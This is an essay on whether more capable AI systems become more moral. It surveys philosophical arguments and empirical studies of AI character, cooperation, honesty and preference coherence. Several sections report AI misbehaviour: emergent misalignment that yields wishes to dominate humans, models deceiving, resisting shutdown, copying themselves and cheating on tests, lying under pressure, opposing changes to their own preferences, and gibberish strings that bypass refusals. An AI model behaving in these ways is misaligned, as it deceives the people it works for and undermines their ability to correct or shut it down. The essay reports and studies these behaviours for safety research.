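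The third premise relies on motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with some motivation to act on it. If a man says that he ought to visit his sick father but feels no inclination to go, an internalist will conclude that he doesn't mean it. Externalists think that he might mean it and not care.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, which would make the real share smaller. The argument therefore depends on a combination of views that probably only a minority of specialists hold.

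The disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume thought that reason alone can't supply a motive, so a mind could be perfectly rational and want anything. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers applied their disagreement to AI. He argued that if Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, then machines that design ever more intelligent machines should also produce ever more moral ones. Chalmers leans towards Hume, but isn't certain. He also warns that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and that a very intelligent machine might lack that kind of rationality.

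He also sees a drawback to the Kantian view. If intelligent systems revise their values whenever they find better ones, it will be harder for developers to give an AI values that its successors keep. That could matter a great deal if the systems reason badly about ethics for a while before they reason well.

The argument might not apply to every dangerous machine, either. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog points out that Kant's view covers only rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A short-sighted machine without any of these might still be extremely good at getting its way.

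### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung answers two versions of the hopeful argument. In the first, moral reasoning is so closely tied to other reasoning that a mind can't excel at one and fail at the other. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something like this, partly because psychopaths tend to have other mental deficits too. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips.

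An AI would also have a reason not to change its goals. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the opposing side, which would make his team less likely to win, so his current goal gives him a reason to keep it. Likewise, an AI that wants paperclips should expect fewer of them if it adopts moral goals.

People do revise their final goals, though, and Dung has two answers. The first is that only basic drives, such as the need to breathe, count as final goals, and nobody can reason those away. This answer is weak because it excludes most of what people care about, including their children and their religion. The better answer is that humans and AIs may differ, so reflection could change a human's final goals without changing an AI's.

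The second version of the hopeful argument, which Dung takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, relies on realism and internalism. Dung asks us to consider an amoralist, perhaps a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and has no wish to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist, as long as she isn't making real moral judgements when she says that something is wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung observes is not comforting.

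I think of premises 2 and 3 as pulling against each other here, and the reason is the word "finding".

If finding a moral truth only means being able to state and apply it correctly, a superintelligence would very probably manage it, but internalism doesn't promise that it would then care. Finding a truth could instead mean sincerely judging it to be true in the internalist's sense, which by definition includes being motivated by it, and great intelligence may not be enough for that.

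Many internalists claim only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that it gives people a motive which other desires can defeat. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, and it might want paperclips more than it wants to do right.

### Could a superintelligence reflect its way to better goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say they think defenders of the orthogonality thesis define machine intelligence too narrowly. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also consider whether the goal is worth pursuing. They accept that instrumental intelligence can be combined with any goal. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that such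 a machine could reflect on its goals as people do.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In the usual story of AI disaster, it can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it apparently can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why its thinking should stop exactly there.

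That is a fair complaint about stories in which the machine is too stupid to understand ethics. But a machine could understand an ethical claim and be unmoved by it. Someone told that stamp collecting matters more than football can understand the claim and still go to the match. Dung likewise distinguishes being able to reconsider a goal from having a motive to change it.

Müller and Cannon also note that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another one. This suggests that reflection would affect some AIs more than others. A machine that wanted only to win at Go would have no other goal that could conflict with winning. Aaronson expects future AIs to have several partial and changeable goals. If one of those were concern for people, reflection might well strengthen that concern, but it might also weaken it, since nothing guarantees which goal would prevail.

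A defender of convergence on the forum LessWrong argues that reason can rule out some goals directly. The defender uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This seems irrational, and a cleverer version of him would presumably notice. The defender expects a superintelligence to likewise notice that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. On this view, if it can discover mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral truths too.

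The defender can also reply that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip-maker is no reason to expect one. We can just as easily imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to reject it.

Parfit's example is good evidence that some preferences are unreasonable, but it doesn't show that a lack of concern for others is unreasonable. The man already cares about his own pain and only has to stop making an arbitrary exception. The same correction would turn an AI that ignored paperclips made on Tuesdays into one that valued paperclips made on any day. The defender replies that the line between oneself and other people is arbitrary too, as Parfit argued, but many philosophers disagree. The defender puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50%.

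### Do ethics professors behave better?

Studying people can at least show whether expert moral reasoning tends to change conduct. If it does, professors of ethics should behave better than other professors. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews 18 measures of whether they do.

Part of the evidence comes from a 2009 survey of 573 professors in five American states. The researchers also sent professors emails that looked like questions from students and counted the replies. All figures in the table are percentages.

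| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call regularly eating mammals morally bad | 60 | 45 | 19 |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Gave at least 3% of income to charity | 66 | 42 | 63 |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| Registered as organ donors | 68 | 65 | 69 |
| Replied to the students' emails | 62 | 59 | 58 |

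In a survey of professors, ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to say they had eaten mammal meat the evening before. Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did, but not noticeably more than professors in other subjects. The researchers promised some ethicists a $10 donation to charity for returning the survey, but this made no difference to how many replied.

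Other measures didn't depend on what professors said about themselves. Ethicists voted about as often as their colleagues. At philosophy conferences, audiences at ethics sessions were just as likely to leave their cups behind as audiences at other sessions. Participants in ethics sessions were also no more likely than other participants to have paid the registration fee. Among obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf in academic libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others.

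Schwitzgebel and Rust then combined 17 of the measures. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The true difference is likely between 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour and 0.8 against them.

A few findings suggest an effect. For example, 27% of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat in a typical week, compared with 14% of professors outside philosophy. But with so many comparisons, some would probably look significant by chance, and people who already worry about animals may be more likely to take up ethics.

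Most of the measures also concern small matters. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they didn't examine whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology. And since everyone in the study was highly educated, the results don't show the effect of education in general, only that a great deal of extra study of ethics makes little difference to how already educated people behave in everyday life.

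These findings are evidence about the third premise. They can't refute internalism, because an internalist can say that the ethicists who ate beef didn't sincerely judge it to be wrong, or that they felt some reluctance but their hunger outweighed it. But neither answer helps the hopeful argument, which works only if moral knowledge changes what the machine does. The findings also fit the hint in Law and colleagues' study that reasoning promotes impartial concern only in people who already care.

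Such studies can't test the first two premises. Counting library books can't establish whether there are moral truths, and a superintelligence might find some that no professor has thought of. The LessWrong defender adds that people often fail to do what they know is best through weakness of will, which a fully rational AI wouldn't suffer from. That could explain why some professors eat beef even though they think it's wrong. But an AI without weakness of will would pursue paperclips just as single-mindedly if it wanted them most.

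## Do AI systems trained on human writing take on human motives?

A machine that wanted only to win at Go would have no motive that learning about ethics could strengthen. Language models are a more hopeful case because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who care about one another.

### How companies make a language model

Work on a language model begins with pre-training. Developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and online discussions, which takes much more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A network that can write such a story must have some way of representing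 ambition, friendship and deceit. (All three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it on conversations between a user and an assistant to make helpful, accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. Companies call all training after pre-training "post-training".

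A network could pick up human-like traits during pre-training, when it learns to portray people with every sort of motive, including murderers and nurses. Because it learns to portray them all, pre-training alone doesn't determine how the finished system will behave. Training as an assistant strengthens some of these traits and weakens others. Reinforcement learning on tasks could then gradually remove them. If the network cheats to get its code past the tests, the training strengthens cheating, even without a human example to copy. Byrnes expects this kind of learning to eventually outweigh whatever a model picked up by imitating people.

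### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines a character, or persona, that the network could already portray. In their account, a pre-trained network can portray many possible assistants, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. Each training example is evidence about which of them the assistant is. Personas that would probably have given the answer in the example become more likely, and the rest less likely. To predict what the finished system will do, we should therefore ask what the selected persona would do. Marks and colleagues don't claim to have invented this idea, and they leave open how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

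If they are right, human psychology is a much better guide to language models than to a program that plays Go. In one of their examples, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No company seems to have a reason to train a model to say this, so the model probably picked it up from the human characters in its pre-training text.

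A better example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to make worse decisions when it did. Training for good results ought to discourage panic, so this looks like a human trait that survived post-training rather than one that post-training rewarded.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also describes patterns of activity inside the network that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues cite work on patterns that are active when a person in ordinary text is being sycophantic or secretive. When researchers strengthened one of these patterns, the assistant showed the same trait. Another pattern, which represents the assistant's own character, existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

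So networks apparently produce the assistant using many of the same mechanisms they use to portray people. This is weaker evidence that the assistant has lasting goals, since a novelist can portray a greedy man convincingly without wanting money.

### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or harming people. Yet the model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a wish to hurt humans or take over the world. On a short list of open questions that the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers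 called the effect "emergent misalignment".

The persona selection model explains it as an inference about the assistant's character. A helpful expert would rarely slip a security hole into a stranger's program, but a malicious one might do it often. With invented numbers, suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being conscientious and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious assistant would write a particular flaw 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One example of the flaw then raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A malicious character would probably also like the idea of ruling the world, so the network starts producing answers that express this too.

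By the same reasoning, the effect should disappear if the user asks for insecure code, because a conscientious assistant and a malicious one would both write it. When researchers added such a request to the examples, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly bad. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully. I think this experiment is the best single piece of evidence for their view, because the code is identical with and without the request and only its implications about the coder differ.

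Other researchers have found a likely mechanism in GPT-4o, a pattern of activity they call the "toxic persona". The pattern also occurs when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it.

Training on one narrow fault can therefore bring out many others, as if faults went together. To some extent they do in people, and someone who cheats customers is probably more likely than average to lie to friends. But the network learned which faults go together from writing about people, and writers exaggerate. The halo effect can lead a biographer who dislikes a king to call him both stupid and cruel. A network trained on such descriptions could link faults more closely than they are linked in real people. Most programmers who leave security holes are careless, not malicious, so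 a faithful copy of human psychology might have become sloppy instead of hostile, although thousands of unmentioned holes do start to look deliberate.

Fiction also has an influence. *The persona selection model* describes a follow-up in which researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film. No human's motives depend on the date in this way. In another follow-up, a model that had learned to use archaic bird names sometimes answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.

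### Why Anthropic wants Claude to resemble a person

Anthropic relies on similar ideas when it trains Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic also has Claude use the document to produce training material, including conversations and rankings of possible answers.

Anthropic could instead have tried to build a system that had no values of its own and simply did as it was told. It chose not to partly because such a system would be less like a human. The range of possible minds is huge, people have experience only with human ones, and Anthropic would rather not move away from those unnecessarily.

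This argument is reasonable, but it is more about how well we can predict a mind than how good the mind is. We know a lot about how people behave, and some of that behavior is alarming. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment were ordinary people, and they took more from their followers as their power grew.

Anthropic also believes that narrow training can have broad effects on character. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wouldn't help the person. A model trained to follow this rule might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

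However, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist if the company legitimately decides to shut it down or retrain it, which few people would accept. Claude may also have no lasting memory, and many copies of it can run at once. Few characters in novels are content with all of this. Marks and colleagues worry that if the assistant's character is human enough to believe that people have mistreated it, it may also resent them and sabotage their work.

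The AI characters in fiction are often worse role models than the human ones. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in stories about AI disasters. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest writing stories about admirable AIs and adding them to the training text. They cite a 2026 study in which more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in the pre-training text made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse.

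If this works, developers will have more control over a model's character than any parent has over a child's. But the character they need is not quite human, so the more they succeed, the less our experience with people will help us predict what the model will do.

### What models say about themselves and what they do

A company could try to check a model's character by giving it a personality test. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's answers to such tests match its behavior. The researchers gave 12 AI assistants a standard personality questionnaire and another about self-control, then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In the conformity test, for example, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a contrary opinion from a user, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured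 risk-taking in a card game, bias between social groups, and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

Training models as assistants made them describe themselves more favorably. In one comparison, six small models rated themselves about half a standard deviation more agreeable and one standard deviation less neurotic (less prone to worry and distress) after post-training than before.

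But these descriptions poorly predicted how the models behaved. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When Han and colleagues instructed models to take on an agreeable personality, the models rated themselves as far more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to users changed little and inconsistently.

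Part of the mismatch may come from the method. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they were largely comparing a model with itself across repeated runs. This is like testing whether a man conforms more on days when he calls himself agreeable, whereas psychologists usually compare different people, whose personalities vary much more. The models are also several generations old, and none reasoned at length before answering. The larger models did somewhat better. The largest one from the Chinese company Alibaba matched the direction found in humans 82% of the time, but it was the only model clearly above chance.

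Even so, a model's description of itself is not evidence that it is kind. Post-training rewards agreeable answers, including a model's claim to be agreeable. As with the shopkeeper, we would have to see what the model did when it could get away with cheating.

### Motives outside the character

Marks and colleagues describe one test that doesn't depend on a model's self-reports. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads, or the task of helping to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The first is among the tasks this model most often prefers, and the second is among those it most avoids. They then had the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin had landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the version that had only been pre-trained typically gave the two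 outcomes about equal probability.

The assistant's preferences affected what the network wrote on somebody else's behalf, so they were evidently not confined to the assistant character. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the persona view, in which the network runs the character neutrally, like an operating system, and has no leanings of its own. The view at the other extreme is that the network is an alien agent that only pretends to be the assistant and could one day stop. Marks and colleagues think the test counts against a purely neutral predictor, but they see several possible explanations for it, including that the assistant's traits have spread to the network's other writing.

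They also describe a possibility between these extremes, in which a system deceives people although none of its characters does. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray Alice as lying, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever someone asks about the Games. In the second case, both characters are honest, because Bob doesn't know who won and Alice is never asked. Examining the characters would therefore not reveal the deception.

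Some of what models do has no obvious human counterpart. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it correctly worked out that the answer was yes, but replied no, then apologised and said yes. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the network is still trying to portray the assistant but doing it badly, as a drunk author might. This explanation is plausible for the arithmetic mistake. But if any odd behaviour can be put down to a bad portrayal, it's hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. And even if a harmful act is out of character for the assistant, it still hurts the victim.

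More reinforcement learning could make human psychology a worse guide to an AI's motives. Programs have become superhuman at Go and chess without training on any human games, so whatever directs their play can't have come from a human character. Marks and colleagues accept that a massive increase in post-training would give goals that don't come from a human character more opportunity to develop in language models.

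Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect the human-like character to last. Training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. If a network can already portray a competent, goal-directed person, there is little need for training to develop a different sort of agent from scratch, at least while the network's work consists of conversations and other things that people do. The argument would be weaker for an AI that ran hundreds of factories from sensor readings. Marks and colleagues hadn't found the persona view becoming less useful as companies greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

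### Do safe motives have to be human ones?

AI systems might still be safe even if reinforcement learning does leave them with strange motives. Carlsmith argues this against Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He published the essay in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, and later wrote parts of Claude's constitution.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with strange drives to take over and create the world it likes best, which would be worthless to us.

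Carlsmith isn't sure that the drives will be so strange. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model, by contrast, learns the concept of honesty in pre-training, before its developers begin to shape its motives. Training can more easily attach a motive to a concept the model already has, though a model can understand honesty without wanting to be honest.

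He also notes that researchers have seen AIs deceive people, resist shutdown and try to copy themselves to other computers, mostly for reasons a person can follow, such as being helpful, preventing harm or finishing a task. Sometimes a model had slipped into a different but recognisable persona, and sometimes it may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue to pursue a bizarre long-term goal. He complains that pessimists treat each bad incident as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but don't treat the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easy.

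That complaint is fair, but a motive can be understandable without being human. Cheating to finish a task is easy to understand, for example, and it is just what Byrnes expects from a planner with no social drives. The record would also look the same if a model had a bizarre goal and hid it well.

Carlsmith has his own doubts. Some of the private reasoning that researchers have published from OpenAI's models gives him a "fairly creepy" sense of a strange mind. He thinks it quite plausible that we would find current systems' motives alien if we really understood them.

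His main argument is that this might not matter as much as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A small error in an AI's goals could ruin everything if we put it in charge of the universe and let it pursue its favourite future without correction, but he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, and he thinks the most important motive for this is a refusal to do certain things, such as lying to the people in charge or resisting shutdown.

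A refusal of this kind applies to actions, not their results. Someone who wanted to minimize the number of lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five. An honest person in Carlsmith's sense considers only whether a statement would be a lie, and if so doesn't make it, even if staying honest now leads them to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would let people switch it off, even though it could then follow no more instructions. In the repeated game, a player who simply refuses to betray anyone would cooperate even with a partner who can't retaliate, without having to care about the partner's points.

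Carlsmith thinks an AI could still make such refusals even if its concepts differed somewhat from ours. Programs that recognise cats in photographs don't do it the way people do, and carefully altered images that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but they still get most new photographs right. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people probably disagree about some unusual cases too. The AI would be dangerous only if it met a situation where the two concepts differed, and the difference led it to seek power rather than just do something odd.

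A capable planner is more likely to meet those cases than this suggests, because it looks for them. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one plan in every thousand. An AI that considers a single plan will rarely go wrong. If it compares 10,000 plans and picks the most profitable one permitted, schmonesty will have wrongly permitted about ten, and the AI's choice may well be one of them. Carlsmith recognises a version of this problem. An AI told to make money for ten years, with a firm rule against lying, could look for a way to mislead people without technically lying, or build a second AI to lie for it. Making the rule absolute might not help, because the AI could then become so cautious about breaking it that it was useless.

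His answer depends partly on limiting the AI's options. If it has only a few ways to seize power and each would probably fail, a moderately strong refusal may be enough. He would also like developers to test an AI thoroughly at one level of ability before giving it more freedom, so that it never becomes cleverer and more powerful at the same time. Both precautions are much easier with AIs of intermediate ability. He is most hopeful about these systems and wants people to use them to research how to make their successors safe.

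A superintelligence could probably find many more routes to power, and people would be less likely to block them all. Carlsmith thinks strange motives might be safe even then, but he calls the prospect extremely scary and says we should try very hard not to bet on it.

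## Do AI systems behave better as they become more capable?

Companies have released hundreds of language models, from small ones that run on a phone to ones that help prove famous theorems. Researchers can therefore give many models the same test of conduct and check whether the more capable ones do better, much as psychologists have studied whether more intelligent people behave better. In people, intelligence has almost no correlation with self-rated kindness or honesty, and a modest one with obeying the law. In AI, the results so far depend on which kind of conduct researchers measure and which company made the model.

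### Models that reason and models that don't

Models that reason at length before answering are generally better at mathematics, coding and planning, so comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family is a rough test of how greater capability affects behavior.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes this comparison for models from four companies. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common fund, which doubles what it receives and splits it equally among the players. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so a player always earns more by keeping the points. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. The models also played a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100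 trials.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but for Claude the difference was small. Claude is also the cleanest comparison, because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, while Li and Shirado had to assume that the models in the other pairs shared most of their training. Some of the large drops may therefore come from how companies trained their reasoning models. But reasoning itself also seems to reduce cooperation. When the researchers made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning before it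 chose, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on the others' contributions. But groups earned less overall the more copies of o1 they contained, and all-o1 groups earned less than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups.

This looks like the reverse of the Warwick experiment, in which the cleverer students cooperated more. But those students knew that another round was likely, and they mostly stopped cooperating when it became less likely. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. The standard answer in game theory is to keep the points if the game is played once, and a reasoning model may have treated the question as a textbook exercise.

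*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep. Before each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. Ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models 5.4 to 12.6. People in the experiment that inspired the game contributed 18.3. o1-mini contributed the least, and its stated reason was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

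All the reasoning models in that study came from OpenAI, so the result may reflect one company's training in 2024 more than reasoning itself. One comparison within the study even shows the opposite trend. o3-mini has three settings for reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the lowest to 11.1 on the middle and 12.6 on the highest. Cost limited the study to one run at the highest setting, though, and the copies of the model in that run swung between giving a lot and giving almost nothing.

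The two studies also got different results for DeepSeek-V3. It rarely cooperated in Li and Shirado's single games, but gave 14.3 tokens out of 20 in the longer game and never came close to giving nothing. Because a model can look selfish in one game and generous in another, neither study shows how cooperative a model is in general. The models tested are also several generations behind those of late 2026.

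### Lying under pressure

A model that says something false may be lying or mistaken, and more capable models are mistaken less often. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated lies from mistakes. They first gave a model a reason to misstate a fact, for example while drafting a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way to find out what it believed. If these answers showed that it didn't believe its first statement, they counted that statement as a lie. If the statement was false but the model believed it, they counted it as an honest mistake.

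Across 1,500 such tests, most of the leading models lied more than a third of the time. The researchers then measured the capability of 27 models by the amount of computing used to train each one. Models trained with more computing tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but less honest, with a correlation of -0.60. In people, the correlation between intelligence and honesty-humility was 0.02.

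The honesty figure probably exaggerates the trend, because a model can lie only about things it has a settled belief about. When a model answered the neutral questions inconsistently, Ren and colleagues recorded it as having no belief, so its answer could not count as a lie. Suppose a small model has a settled belief in 50% of the tests and lies in half of those, or 25% of all tests. A large model that has a settled belief in 90% of the tests and lies in 40% of those will lie in 36% of all tests. The large model scores as less honest, although it is less likely to lie when it has a settled belief.

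Some of the tests also include requests for text that would mislead other people, so a model that is better at doing what its user wants may do worse on them.

Comparisons within a company are more encouraging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of the tests and its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 33%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's two games, lied in 43%, while the ordinary V3 lied in 54%. Ren and colleagues think that higher honesty scores depend mostly on how developers design and later train their models. If they are right, a company could use those choices to help make a more capable model more honest too.

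### Do abler models have more consistent preferences?

How an AI system behaves depends partly on its goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that language models have stable preferences. They presented pairs of imagined outcomes to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They measured the models' capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

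Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has circular preferences, so none of the drinks is their first choice. AI models had fewer circular preferences as they became more capable, and for the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options were circular. The choices of more capable models were also easier to describe with a single scale of value.

Consistency matters here because a system with consistent aims could pursue them over a long time. It doesn't make those aims good, since a miser who always puts money first is also very consistent. The findings on what the models preferred were mixed. More capable models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences would be reversed, which is worrying if developers ever need to correct them. But they were also more averse to gaining power by force, and their liking for other kinds of power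 did not change consistently with capability.

Some of the results were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't say that the lives were equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and Casper, 2025) found that survey-style measures of models' cultural values were highly unstable when the questions were presented differently. A figure that depends on how a question is presented is weak evidence about what a model would do with real lives at stake.

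In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse. One of the resulting seven-level scales runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment to a person feeling happier than ever before. They compared every level with the same fixed alternatives. Making the person happier should not make a model less likely to prefer that happiness to saving one alligator. Yet it did for one model at two of the six increases, according to a summary of the same name from the researchers' lab, MINT.

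On average, 16 model versions passed this test in only 59.5% of comparisons. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was not the most consistent.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped all three, though it made a model called GLM-4.5 less consistent. The test also counts a single small dip as a failure, even if the model's choices otherwise rise steadily. But a model that picks the same side at every step passes, because its choices never fall. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80%, and its choices changed unusually little from step to step.

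A version of GLM-4.5 with only pre-training passed 10% of the time, while the finished model, with reasoning off, passed 80%. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that later training mostly selects one character from many. A finished model's consistency may therefore come more from that selection than from ability.

In both studies, the models only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. They measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models made fewer circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A (a correlation of -0.67). Some weaker models had a strong tendency to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models, the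 correlation was -0.60 for questions and -0.25 for work tasks. Chance could easily explain the work-task result in so small a sample.

More capable models were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as alphabetizing words. No company would want this, since many customers buy AI to do that kind of work. All 20 models, weak and strong, tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. Ren and colleagues' honesty test would miss this, because a model that picks a different question doesn't have to lie.

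### The hot mess theory

Many warnings about superintelligence assume that a very intelligent machine would pursue some goal single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubted this because humans are the most intelligent animals but also a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. He suspected that greater intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent.

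To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them drew up a list of 60 entries, made up of people, other living things, organisations and AI models. One group then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entry's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Neither group knew his theory. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

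The survey measures the scientists' impressions of coherence, which varied widely. Sohl-Dickstein himself points out that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. If so, a superintelligence with a consistent plan might also seem incoherent to us.

Even if the pattern is real, it offers little protection. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub argues that the danger depends on how much influence a system has on its surroundings. People, for example, are inconsistent in many ways and have still cleared the orangutans' forest.

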